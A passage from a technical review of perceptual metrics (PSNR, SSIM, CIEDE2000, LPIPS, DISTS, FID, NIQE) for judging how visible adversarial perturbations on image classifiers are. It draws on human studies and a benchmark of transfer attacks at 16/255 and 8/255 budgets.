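The alternating pixels have by far the worst SSIM of the three changes. The tint hardly affects SSIM because the greyscale conversion gives green most of the weight, so the grey level drops by less than 3. Measured by CIEDE2000, the tint is about three times as large as either of the other changes. Most people would probably notice the tint first, and on a sharp screen some might miss the alternating pixels.

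### LPIPS and DISTS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, LPIPS, passes both images through an image classifier and compares what happens inside it. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out the calculation. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS rescales every such list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins all the lists into one long vector φ. The distance between two images is

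$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and the original image produces activations (3, 4) at some position, which rescale to (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image produces (6, 8), the rescaled values are the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. If it produces (4, 3), they become (0.8, 0.6) and the position adds 0.08 to the layer's squared total, before dividing by the number of positions. LPIPS therefore depends on the relative strengths of the features at each position, not their overall strength. It also combines early layers, which respond to fine detail, with later layers, which respond to larger patterns, so it is not tied to one scale as SSIM is.

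Laidlaw and colleagues used a simplified version of LPIPS. The original, by Zhang and colleagues, also weights the channels to fit human judgements, and it sums squared differences without taking the square root at the end. The underlying classifier can be AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. Scores from different versions shouldn't be in the same column, and readers can't tell which version was used if a column is labelled only "LPIPS".

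DISTS, short for deep image structure and texture similarity, uses the same kind of network features but compares them with two SSIM-like fractions:

$$D(x,x')=1-\sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{2\mu_{ij}\mu'_{ij}+c_1}{\mu_{ij}^2+\mu'^2_{ij}+c_1}+\beta_{ij}\,\frac{2\sigma^{\times}_{ij}+c_2}{\sigma_{ij}^2+\sigma'^2_{ij}+c_2}\right)$$

For channel j of layer i, μ is the average over the whole image, σ² the variance and σ^× the covariance between the two images. The weights α and β come from training and add up to 1. The first fraction compares how much of a feature each image contains, as a measure of texture, and the second compares whether the feature appears in the same places. According to *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023), these global measures and a smoother way of shrinking the feature maps make DISTS tolerant of both local and global distortions. Replacing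 one patch of grass with another changes DISTS little, and a person would hardly mind either. However, averaging over the whole image also dilutes the effect of an alteration in one corner.

### FID and NIQE

The Fréchet Inception distance, FID, does not compare an altered image with its original at all. It compares two sets of images. Each image goes through the classifier Inception v3, which yields 2,048 numbers from a late layer. FID then takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers over each set:

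$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu-\mu'\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big).$$

FID does not pair each photograph with its altered copy, so shuffling the altered images leaves the score unchanged. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation* that FID is imprecise for individual images because its precision depends on the size of the set. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from the 1,000 images that many transfer papers use for testing. Small sets raise the score, so FID values are comparable only if they are computed on the same number of images.

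FID is sensitive to a shift across the whole image set, such as when a generator lays the same texture over every photograph, but a handful of badly spoiled images among a thousand hardly changes it. FID can also mislead when an attack uses Inception v3, a popular surrogate. Such an attack deliberately disturbs that network, and FID measures the disturbance in the same or a nearly identical network, regardless of how the images look.

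NIQE, the Natural Image Quality Evaluator, is a no-reference score. It subtracts the local average from each pixel's brightness and divides by the local standard deviation. In clean photographs the resulting values follow a regular bell-like distribution, which noise, blur and compression distort. NIQE describes the shape of that distribution in each patch of the image with 36 numbers, fits a mean ν and covariance Σ to them, and measures the distance to the same quantities from a collection of undistorted photographs:

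$$\mathrm{NIQE}=\sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{\top}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)} .$$

A lower NIQE score means a more natural-looking image. NIQE uses only brightness, and a blue car is as natural as a red one, so an attack that turns a red car blue could go undetected. A grainy photograph scores badly even before an attack, so the useful figure is the rise in NIQE from the clean image to the altered one. NIQE normally uses patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and an image of 224 by 224 has room for only four of them, which is little data for estimating the covariance of 36 features.

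### Testing the metrics on people

In 2018 Sharif, Bauer and Reiter used thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test whether images at the same pixel distance from an original look alike to people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in the study could put two altered thumbnails into different categories even though both were equally far from the original in the L0 (number of altered values), L2 or L-infinity norm. Sen and colleagues thought this test too coarse, because a person notices that something is wrong with a normal-sized photograph long before mistaking a cat for a dog. They also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because others had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception.

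Their own experiment measured the point at which a change becomes just noticeable. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299 by 299 pixels and pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration one step at a time. They could also step back, and they submitted the image at which they first saw a difference. Of the ten kinds of alteration, two followed the directions of real attacks, FGSM and PGD. The researchers designed the other eight, which ranged from a single red value to a box covering the whole picture. Of 68 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 42 passed all four attention checks.

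If a norm matched perception, all just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original. They were not under either the L-infinity or the L2 norm. On the cat photograph, the typical participant noticed an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle once its pixel values had changed by 35, and a 101-by-101 square once they had changed by 12. On the macaw photograph, the median just-noticeable L2 distance was about 1,049 (an RMSE of 2.0) for the PGD pattern and 4,402 (an RMSE of 8.5) for a change that pushed every value towards mid-grey. People who could flip back and forth between the original and the altered version thus noticed PGD noise on the macaw at a fifth of the RMSE of 10.0 that Zhao and colleagues' figures imply for PGD at a budget of 16.

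One comparison disposes of all the norms together. Two alterations of the cat each changed 288 red values by the same amount, one at random places and one around the eyes. If s values each change by a, the p-norm of the change is

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{s}a^p\right)^{1/p}=a\,s^{1/p},$$

which does not depend on where the values are. So for any p, people should notice both alterations at the same a. They noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 and the scattered one at 62.

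SSIM and a deep embedding distance, measured between images in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, did no better than pixel norms under the same test. Both differed between just-noticeable versions of the panda. On the macaw, the embedding distance had a median of 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD pattern, although the experiment made both equally noticeable. Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm varied least over all the just-noticeable images. To compare measures with different units, they divided each by the distance from the photograph to a black image. This favours any measure for which small changes are tiny relative to the distance to black, so the result is weak evidence for the 3-norm.

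Laidlaw and colleagues judged LPIPS far more favourably. They tested seven attacks, including L-infinity, L2, recolouring and pixel-shifting attacks, at three strengths each. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. About 14,000 answers covered 2,800 pairs. The study defined an attack's perceptibility at each strength as the share of "different" answers. The average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated with perceptibility at r = 0.94. ResNet-50 did nearly as well, and even a network with random weights did better than the L2 distance.

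### Why Sen's and Laidlaw's verdicts differ

The two experiments tested different deep metrics. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, without rescaling, while LPIPS uses all layers and rescales the features at every position. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the classifier's decision, which adversarial attacks are designed to change, so a large distance there is expected for PGD. The failure of the Inception embedding is therefore stronger evidence against raw classifier features than against LPIPS.

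The studies also differed in their tasks and in how they altered the images. Sen's participants controlled the strength themselves and could watch the picture change as they pressed the key, which makes tiny differences easy to notice. Laidlaw's participants saw each image once, for a second, with a blank in between that hides any flicker. Sen and colleagues built dots, boxes and eye-shaped changes specifically to separate the norms from one another. Laidlaw and colleagues used only real attacks, all of which spread their changes over the picture.

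Averaging probably accounts for the largest part of the gap. Sen and colleagues required a metric to give the same value for every just-noticeable version of a photograph, so one clear counterexample was enough to reject it. Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages, with one point for each attack at each strength, or 21 points at most. A correlation between averages can be far higher than the correlation for single images. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the LPIPS distance of an image equals the true visibility of its attack setting plus a scatter whose variance is four times the variance between settings. Across single images, the correlation with visibility is 1/√5, or 0.45. With 133 images averaged in each setting, which is what 2,800 pairs over 21 settings allow, it is

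$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/133}}\approx 0.99 .$$

LPIPS can reliably show which attack is more visible on average even when it is a poor guide to whether people will notice the perturbation in a particular photograph. Ranking transfer attacks requires only the average comparison, so Laidlaw's result is the more relevant of the two. It may not carry over fully, however, because the images came from attacks on classifiers adversarially trained against each attack, and such perturbations tend to follow the content of the picture more than those from ordinary surrogates do.

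### Two larger studies

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 metrics with 30,369 human annotations. Ten of its 20 attacks were ordinary adversarial attacks, mostly with a budget of 8, and ten were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model so that a hidden mark in an image triggers a wrong answer. Computer science students judged the images under three conditions: beside the original, after seeing three clean images from the same collection, or with nothing to compare. The researchers first tried Mechanical Turk but abandoned it because the answers were close to random even for identical pairs. Laidlaw's workers do not seem to have had this problem, since they called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

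In the other study, Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected ratings in a laboratory. They made 10,586 adversarial images from 400 photographs with twelve attacks, including FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, on Inception v3. Fifteen of the 60 observers rated each image. Observers first had five seconds to spot a difference from the original, and rated how annoying it was if they saw one. Otherwise, they could open a map of the difference, amplified 5 to 20 times, and the rating depended on how much amplification they needed to see the change. This second step distinguishes between perturbations that ordinary rating scales would all class as invisible.

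The table gives the absolute values of Spearman correlations with human judgement, so higher is always better. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree.

| Metric | *Hide and Seek*, original shown | *Hide and Seek*, clean samples shown | *Hide and Seek*, nothing shown | *Hide and Seek*, noise attacks only, clean samples shown | Liu, Zhou and colleagues, original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
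| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | No figure |

The fourth column is the closest to a comparison of transfer attacks, because it leaves out coloured filters, stickers and other large changes. The L-infinity norm is practically useless there. Most of the attacks had the same or nearly the same budget, and Carlini–Wagner, which was among the hardest to notice, had a larger L-infinity norm than FGSM. The other four metrics are almost tied.

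All five metrics matched human judgement less well when people could not see the original, because a full-reference metric gives an image the same score either way. For example, people noticed an Instagram-style filter in 98.6% of pairs when the original was beside the filtered photo, but in only 33 to 39% of cases otherwise. The filtered photo's score was equally bad in both situations. The drop was smallest for LPIPS.

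PSNR's high marks need some care because Liu, Zhou and colleagues included most attacks at several strengths, with five budgets for FGSM alone, and PSNR easily orders the strengths of one pattern. A comparison at a fixed budget requires ordering different patterns at the same strength, which is harder. In one of their examples, PSNR gets the order wrong. An FGSM image had a PSNR of 28.35 dB and a human score of 0.33, where 1 is the stealthiest. An image from GUAP, which also shifts pixels, had a worse PSNR of 27.36 dB but a better human score of 0.58. A gap of one decibel between two kinds of attack therefore does not prove that people would see a difference in the same direction.

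Their own remedy is A2SM, a model trained to predict the human score. It combines features from a convolutional network and a vision transformer and gives more weight to regions where the change is strong or the image content is important. On images it had not seen, it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.978, but those images came from the same twelve attacks at the same settings, so the figure does not establish how A2SM would do on a new attack. When the researchers trained it on a general collection of distorted images instead, it scored 0.875 on the adversarial ones, slightly below PSNR. The human scores are also open to question, because the stated rule discards any rating outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean. With 15 raters, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation to either side, so the rule, applied as written, would discard most of the ratings and keep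 only those near the mean.

Neither study settles how well the remaining metrics match human judgement. *Hide and Seek* did not test CIEDE2000, DISTS, FID or NIQE. Ghildyal and Liu tested DISTS and other metrics on ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, using 12,227 cases in which all the human judges agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to the original. DISTS matched the judges' choice in 91.3% of cases and LPIPS with AlexNet in 92.4%, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for the L2 distance.

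### Fooling the metrics

Small adversarial perturbations can change the output of a metric built on a neural network, just as they can change a classifier's. Ghildyal and Liu showed this on those 12,227 cases by adding a tiny perturbation to the image closer to the original until the metric ranked it as the more distant one. Their PGD attack changed each colour value by at most about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, and they judged the perturbations invisible. Among the cases where the metric's ranking had matched people's before the attack, PGD reversed the ranking in 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet, 54% for SSIM, 24% for the L2 distance and 21% for DISTS.

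The perturbations also transferred to metrics that had not been attacked. Ghildyal and Liu shifted pixels slightly to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then added 20 steps of PGD. The resulting images reversed 43% of the rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 33% by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by L2.

In these experiments the perturbation raised the metric's distance while people saw no change. The same error can be expected when LPIPS is used to score transfer attacks, even if nobody is trying to fool the metric, because transfer attacks search for changes that disrupt classifiers in general and LPIPS computes its distance from a classifier's features. An attack that transfers better may therefore get a worse LPIPS score than its visibility warrants. Feature disruption attacks seem most likely to be affected, since they target the internal layers directly. None of these studies measured the size of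 the effect on transfer attacks. Computing LPIPS with a network that is neither a surrogate nor a target in the comparison is a partial precaution, since the perturbations may transfer to that network too.

Metrics can also make the opposite error and give a visibly altered image a good score, though producing this error takes some effort. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did so by adding a faint FGSM perturbation, with a budget of 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale, to images that were already altered. A2SM's predicted stealthiness rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, depending on the strength of the earlier alteration, though the images looked much the same. The researchers advise using simple metrics when making adversarial images and learned metrics only for judging them afterwards.

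If an attack has a perceptual metric in its loss function or constraint, that metric should not decide the comparison, because the attack will do well on it partly by having optimized for it. The images may still look good. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks that search within an LPIPS limit, and in their human study, which measured perceptibility by people's answers rather than LPIPS scores, these were the strongest attacks at a given perceptibility. The usual transfer attacks respect an L-infinity cap and never compute a perceptual score, so deliberate optimization for the metric isn't a concern.

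### Which metrics to report together

For attacks under the same L-infinity budget, a reasonable set of metrics is PSNR, SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS. PSNR measures the overall size of the change and improves only when the pixels change less. It also did as well as any simple metric in both large studies. SSIM accounts for masking, so it penalises noise in a sky more than noise in grass. CIEDE2000 detects tints, which PSNR treats like any other change and greyscale SSIM hardly registers. LPIPS covers broader patterns and agreed best with human judgement when people had no original to look at. SSIM under-penalises broad patterns, CIEDE2000 over-penalises fine colour noise, and LPIPS may over-penalise perturbations that transfer well. Because these biases differ, agreement among all four metrics is stronger evidence than a good score on any one of them.

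DISTS is a sensible addition where LPIPS looks suspect, because DISTS proved much harder to fool directly. FID is worth reporting for generative attacks if every attack supplies the same number of images and Inception v3 was not the surrogate. The change in NIQE from the clean images suits claims about a viewer who never sees the original. NIQE should not be the only metric, since it doesn't measure whether the altered image still resembles the original.

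The table should also list the window and colour handling for SSIM, the network and version for LPIPS, and the peak value for PSNR, along with the spread of each metric across images. An attack that is invisible on nine photographs and obvious on the tenth, perhaps because the tenth is mostly sky, can have the same average as one that is faintly visible on all ten. The median and the results for the worst tenth of the images would distinguish the two. If the four metrics rank two attacks differently, researchers cannot tell from the metrics which is more visible and need to show the images to people.

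## Measuring visibility at a fixed budget

Zhao and colleagues scored 23 transfer attacks and PGD on PSNR, SSIM, CIEDE2000, LPIPS and FID. They released a first version of the evaluation in 2022 and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. The figures below come from the journal version.

### How the benchmark works

Three of the 23 attacks are from the gradient stabilization family, and five are from each of the other four families. Each attack altered the same 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, about five per category, within a budget of 16/255. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, but according to the paper's list of settings, four of the five generative attacks, including CDA and BIA, trained their generators against the larger ResNet-152. Some of their success may therefore come from the different surrogate.

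Most transfer attacks combine several techniques. For example, a paper that proposes a new way to resize or shift the image usually adds momentum as well. Zhao and colleagues reduced every attack to its core technique, so their DI is PGD with image resizing and no other change. This isolates how each technique changes the look of an image, but the results don't describe the combinations that people usually run. Zhao and colleagues warn that combining attacks produces less stealthy images.

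The other settings varied by attack family. Gradient stabilization attacks ran for ten iterations, because their success peaked by then and often fell afterward. The other iterative families ran for 50 because they were still improving. Input augmentation attacks averaged the gradient over five altered copies of the image, and most of the feature disruption attacks targeted the same middle layer of the ResNet-50. The generators were trained with a budget of 10, and their output was clipped to 16.

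All of these choices were made for high transfer, without regard to visibility. They also differ greatly in the amount of computation they require. DI needs 250 gradient computations per image (50 iterations with five copies), while MI needs ten.

The team repeated the experiments five times on 1,000 images to check that the results were stable. Sixteen attacks contain no randomness and gave identical results each time. For the other seven, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points, so the attacks' randomness cannot explain the larger gaps below.

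The values in the CIEDE2000 column are oddly low. PGD scores 0.662 and the worst attack 1.022, although a uniform shift of 16 on a grey patch scores about 6. They are probably rescaled averages. They are still useful for ranking the attacks, but they aren't comparable with the usual threshold of 1 for a noticeable difference.

### Success and visibility at 16/255

The table shows PGD and seven of the attacks. FIA and ILA are feature disruption attacks. FIA disturbs only the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, and ILA adjusts an existing perturbation to have a larger effect on a middle layer. BIA is a generative attack that trains a generator to disturb middle-layer features.

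| Attack | Family | Success on DenseNet-121 (%) | Success on ViT (%) | PSNR (dB, higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 79.6 | 21.2 | 28.11 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| MI | Gradient stabilization | 85.7 | 31.4 | 24.85 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| DI | Input augmentation | 99.0 | 36.9 | 27.99 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| TI | Input augmentation | 96.9 | 34.5 | 27.90 | 0.178 | 54.7 |
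| FIA | Feature disruption | 97.5 | 61.8 | 26.53 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| ILA | Feature disruption | 94.5 | 38.3 | 26.22 | 0.223 | 119.0 |
| CDA | Generative | 99.2 | 82.1 | 24.20 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |
| BIA | Generative | 97.1 | 50.3 | 24.59 | 0.400 | 230.5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that almost all transfer attacks are more perceptible than PGD under the same cap, and that attacks that transfer better tend to be more perceptible. They take this as evidence that stealthiness "may be at odds with transferability".

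Their results support the first conclusion. They ran RFA in two versions, so the full table has 24 rows besides PGD, the baseline. Across five metrics, PGD scores better in 118 of the 120 comparisons. The two exceptions are the SSIM scores of the RFA versions.

But many of those 118 differences are tiny. DI's LPIPS is 0.176 to PGD's 0.175, and its PSNR is 0.12 dB lower. TI and DSM, a surrogate refinement attack that retrains the surrogate on another network's softened predictions, are nearly as close to PGD. DI raises success against DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.0%, TI to 96.9% and DSM to 95.7%. Probably no one could see the difference between these attacks and PGD, so calling them "more perceptible" is arithmetically correct but misleading.

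MI, by contrast, has an LPIPS 66% higher than PGD's and a PSNR more than 3 dB lower, because momentum drives more values to the limit. It gains only six points on DenseNet-121 and ten on the vision transformer. DI does better than MI against both models and on every visibility metric except FID, but it takes more computing time.

The second conclusion, that visibility rises with transferability, can be tested on all 24 rows. Zhao and colleagues don't report a correlation, but one can be calculated from their tables. In the table below, a positive Spearman correlation means that more successful attacks tended to be more visible. The lower two rows use results from the paper's appendix, which repeats the experiment at 8/255.

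| Budget and target model | Visibility by PSNR | Visibility by LPIPS | Visibility by FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, DenseNet-121 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| 16/255, ViT | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 8/255, DenseNet-121 | −0.37 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| 8/255, ViT | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.46 |

With only 24 rows, correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily arise by chance. Measured by LPIPS, attacks that transfer better show no sign of being more visible, and on DenseNet-121 at 8/255 they are, if anything, less visible. Measured by PSNR, better transfer goes with greater visibility only on the vision transformer at 16/255. The vision transformer is probably the more informative target at this budget, because 16 of the 24 rows exceed 90% on DenseNet-121 and are hard to tell apart.

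FID supports the claim throughout, but it is the metric most likely to do so for a reason other than visibility. It is computed from the features of Inception v3, and an attack that transfers well disturbs the features of many networks, including that one. At 16/255, FID's correlation with success against Inception v3 is 0.73, slightly higher than its correlation with success against either target in the table. FID therefore partly measures how well an attack transfers, regardless of how its images look.

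This is the most likely explanation for DI's unusual scores. Its FID is almost twice PGD's, while its PSNR, SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS are all within 1% of PGD's. If its images looked different from PGD's, at least one of those four metrics should have changed too. DI also raises success against Inception v3 from 43.6% to 69.8%.

CDA's FID of 1,098.6 is nearly five times the next highest. Zhao and colleagues note that classifiers label almost all CDA images "harp", so the images may crowd into one small region of feature space, which would raise FID sharply. The figure could also be an error in the table, since the same attack has an FID of only 75.6 at 8/255. Either way, it is a poor guide to how much more visible CDA is than the other attacks. CDA's LPIPS of 0.337 is better than BIA's 0.400, the worst in the benchmark.

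### Why DI scores differently elsewhere

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures visibility at 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate and calculates LPIPS with AlexNet. Its LPIPS results for PGD and MI are close to those of Zhao and colleagues, but its input augmentation attack, DIM, looks far more visible than DI.

| Attack | LPIPS, Zhao and colleagues | PSNR, Zhao and colleagues | LPIPS, Dai and colleagues | PSNR, Dai and colleagues |
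|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.175 | 28.11 | 0.155 | 28.61 |
| MI, or MI-FGSM | 0.290 | 24.85 | 0.289 | 26.92 |
| DI, or DIM | 0.176 | 27.99 | 0.296 | 26.89 |

The difference almost certainly comes from momentum. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced plain DI without momentum. According to a comment in the *DI 2 FGSM* code, setting the momentum parameter to 1 gives a separate attack, M-DI²-FGSM, which later papers often call DIM.

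Dai and colleagues don't state whether their DIM includes momentum. They call PGD their "non-momentum baseline" and describe DIM only as an input-transformation attack. Their DIM probably does include momentum, though, because they follow the evaluation setup of TransferAttack, the code library that accompanies the review by Wang and colleagues, and MI-FGSM is the default optimizer for most of the attacks in that review. Their DIM and MI-FGSM scores also differ by only 0.007 on LPIPS and 0.03 dB on PSNR. Random resizing alone is unlikely to double PGD's LPIPS and match MI-FGSM so closely.

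If their DIM does include momentum, the two studies agree that the visible change comes from momentum and that random resizing adds almost none. In Zhao and colleagues' results, adding random resizing to PGD leaves LPIPS almost unchanged and raises success against DenseNet-121 by 19 points. In Dai and colleagues' results, adding it to MI-FGSM also leaves LPIPS almost unchanged and raises the average success rate from 42.9% to 57.1%. That average includes the surrogate and seven other models, so it isn't comparable with the rates in Zhao and colleagues' tables.

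The gap of about 2 dB in PSNR for MI needs another explanation. Dai and colleagues ran ten steps of 1.6, which add up to exactly the budget. Zhao and colleagues also ran ten iterations, but probably with larger steps, since their MI perturbations come much closer to filling the budget. Yet LPIPS barely differs between the two, so perturbations with similar LPIPS can differ considerably in size.

Readers comparing papers therefore need more than an attack's name. "DI", with an LPIPS of 0.176, and "DIM", with 0.296, are different attacks under the same cap, and a table that omits the momentum setting can lead readers to mistake one's visibility for the other's.

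### Which families an equal-budget ranking flatters

Averages over each family show where the visibility goes. The surrogate refinement row includes both versions of RFA.

| Family | DenseNet-121 success at 16/255 (%) | ViT success at 16/255 (%) | LPIPS at 16/255 | DenseNet-121 success at 8/255 (%) | ViT success at 8/255 (%) | LPIPS at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 21.2 | 0.175 | 53.9 | 12.7 | 0.058 |
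| Gradient stabilization | 88.3 | 31.9 | 0.298 | 70.4 | 18.0 | 0.109 |
| Input augmentation | 94.4 | 32.7 | 0.186 | 80.0 | 18.0 | 0.067 |
| Feature disruption | 85.5 | 41.8 | 0.243 | 65.7 | 20.4 | 0.089 |
| Surrogate refinement | 91.5 | 47.6 | 0.195 | 73.4 | 22.4 | 0.074 |
| Generative modelling | 95.0 | 60.8 | 0.308 | 62.5 | 18.6 | 0.118 |

Ranking attacks by success at 16/255 favors the generative attacks most. They have the highest average success on both target models, but their LPIPS is 76% above PGD's, the largest increase of any family. On DenseNet-121, their success rate is nearly the same as that of input augmentation, whose images are much closer to PGD's, and a table of success rates alone would not show this difference. Ten graduate students who compared the images for Zhao and colleagues also judged the generative attacks the least stealthy.

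The extra visibility comes with better transfer. On the vision transformer, the generative family leads input augmentation by 28 points. Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images from each attack to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data they didn't know, and counted how often its top label changed. Four of the five generative attacks changed the label for at least 80 images, and GAPF, which trains its generator to disturb internal features, changed it for 94. No other attack changed it for more than 79. DI changed it for 65 and PGD for 55. With 100 images, a ten-point gap could be luck, but the 29-point gap between GAPF and DI is too large for that.

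Gradient stabilization attacks produce images nearly as visible as the generative ones by LPIPS, but they succeed much less often. Two of these attacks, NI and PI, extend MI by also looking ahead along the direction of recent gradients. Both have a PSNR of about 26.0 dB, which is better than MI's, but their LPIPS is slightly worse, so reducing the total change to the image did not make them less visible by LPIPS. MI ranks above PGD in ordinary comparisons partly because it uses more of the budget. The same effect extends well beyond this family, because many attacks in other papers include momentum.

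The feature disruption attacks also produce clearly more visible perturbations, though their gains in success vary. FIA almost triples PGD's success on the vision transformer, with an LPIPS 29% higher than PGD's. ILA has about the same LPIPS as FIA but does little better than DI on the vision transformer and worse than DI on DenseNet-121. TAP and AA, an attack that pushes the image's features towards those of an image from another category, are both less successful than PGD on DenseNet-121 and much more visible.

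Ignoring visibility in a ranking helps input augmentation least, since its LPIPS is only 6% above PGD's on average. Most surrogate refinement attacks also benefit little. SGM, which favours gradients that pass through a ResNet's shortcut connections, has an LPIPS close to PGD's too, but its gain in success over PGD is uncertain. The main table gives its success on DenseNet-121 as 79.1%, slightly below PGD's, while another table in the same paper gives 90.3%.

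The version of RFA whose surrogate was trained to resist very small L2 perturbations had the best trade-off between transfer and visibility in the benchmark. It reached 99.1% on DenseNet-121 and 63.1% on the vision transformer with an LPIPS of 0.185. The generative attack TTP did about as well on both models with an LPIPS of 0.270. NAA, a feature disruption attack that uses a more refined estimate of which features matter, was less successful than this version of RFA against all four target models and worse on all five metrics. Strong transfer therefore does not always require a more visible change, although training such a surrogate takes a lot of computation because it has to train on adversarial images.

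Dai and colleagues go further and attribute the apparent trade-off to the use of a single budget. Even without that argument, the published averages show that much of the difference in visibility at 16/255 is between kinds of method, and that some kinds greatly improve transfer without making perturbations more visible.

### The repeat at 8/255

Zhao and colleagues repeated the success and visibility measurements at 8/255 and reported that their findings still held. The visibility findings did hold. PGD again has better PSNR, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS scores than every other attack. It also does better on the remaining metrics, except that the RFA version whose surrogate was trained against L-infinity perturbations has better SSIM and FID scores. That version is weak at this budget, with 22.7% success on DenseNet-121, because its surrogate was trained to resist perturbations of exactly this size.

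Halving the budget makes every perturbation much less visible. PGD's LPIPS drops from 0.175 to 0.058, and its PSNR rises by 5.5 dB. (Exactly halving every change would add 6.0 dB.) DI's LPIPS is again only slightly higher than PGD's, at 0.062, though its FID is now slightly more than twice PGD's. On DenseNet-121, DI succeeds on 91.6% of images, and its advantage over PGD grows from 19 points to 38. MI remains much more visible than DI, with an LPIPS of 0.104, and less successful, at 67.2%.

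The ranking by success changes considerably, though. On DenseNet-121, the generative family averages 62.5% and input augmentation 80.0%, whereas the two were level at the larger budget. On the vision transformer, the generative family's lead shrinks from 28 points to less than one. Its images are still the most visible of any family at the same cap, with an average LPIPS about twice PGD's.

This is probably because the generators depend on a large budget. Clipping to a tighter cap removes more of a generator's pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that generative attacks generally succeed more often as the cap loosens. They suggest that TTP performs especially poorly at small budgets because it is designed to embed another category's features in the image, which is difficult with small changes.

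The drop does not affect every generator equally. GAPF had the highest success of any attack on DenseNet-121 at 8/255, at 93.5%. The training budget may also explain part of the weakness. When Zhao and colleagues trained GAP, the oldest of the five, with budgets from 4 to 32, its success at 16/255 varied by about 25 points. But budgets of 8 to 16 worked best whatever the cap at test time, which suggests that retraining the generators for 8/255 would not restore their lead.

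The ranking of attacks at a fixed budget depends on which budget the researchers choose. Generative attacks look like the strongest family at 16/255, but at 8/255 they look fairly ordinary, with unusually visible perturbations. A paper that reports only the larger budget gives them the more favourable comparison.

### Tracing which attack made an image

Zhao and colleagues also measured a second kind of stealthiness, separate from visibility, by testing whether someone who has an adversarial image can tell which attack produced it. They counted an attack as less stealthy if it was easier to trace.

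They altered each of 500 photographs with all 24 methods, including PGD, which gave 12,000 adversarial images. A ResNet-18 classifier trained on most of these images identified the correct method for 60.4% of the rest, compared with 4.2% for random guessing. It identified the correct family for 75.6%, compared with about 21% for always guessing one of the five-member families.

The classifier identified generative attacks perfectly. They make up five of the 24 methods, so its accuracy on the other 19 must have averaged about 50%. It did badly on PI, whose perturbations resemble those of MI and NI, and on the input augmentation attacks, which resemble several other methods.

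In a second version of the test, the tracer gets only the labels that a classifier assigned to the image, in order of confidence. Zhao and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classification method, on the top N labels. Its accuracy was 14.6% with one label, peaked at 18.5% with five, and declined slowly to 17.0% with all 1,000, still more than four times the rate of random guessing. Gradient stabilization and input augmentation attacks produce wrong labels spread fairly evenly over the categories, while the other families' wrong labels are concentrated in a few, often highly textured ones such as "brain coral" and "jigsaw puzzle". CDA can be identified from a single label because it tends to produce "harp".

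These results confirm that attacks under the same cap leave different and fairly consistent patterns. An operator who found a batch of adversarial images could therefore often identify the family of tools that made them, and probably the specific tool if the attack was generative. This would be a risk to the attacker even if no person could see the perturbations.

The classifier's results are weak evidence of whether a person would notice the perturbations. Every image in the experiment was adversarial, so the classifier never had to tell an altered photograph from a clean one. It was also trained on 400 labelled examples of each method and could use patterns too faint for people to see. For example, it could easily identify an attack that changed the same few hundred pixels by 1 in every photograph, even though the change would be invisible to a person.

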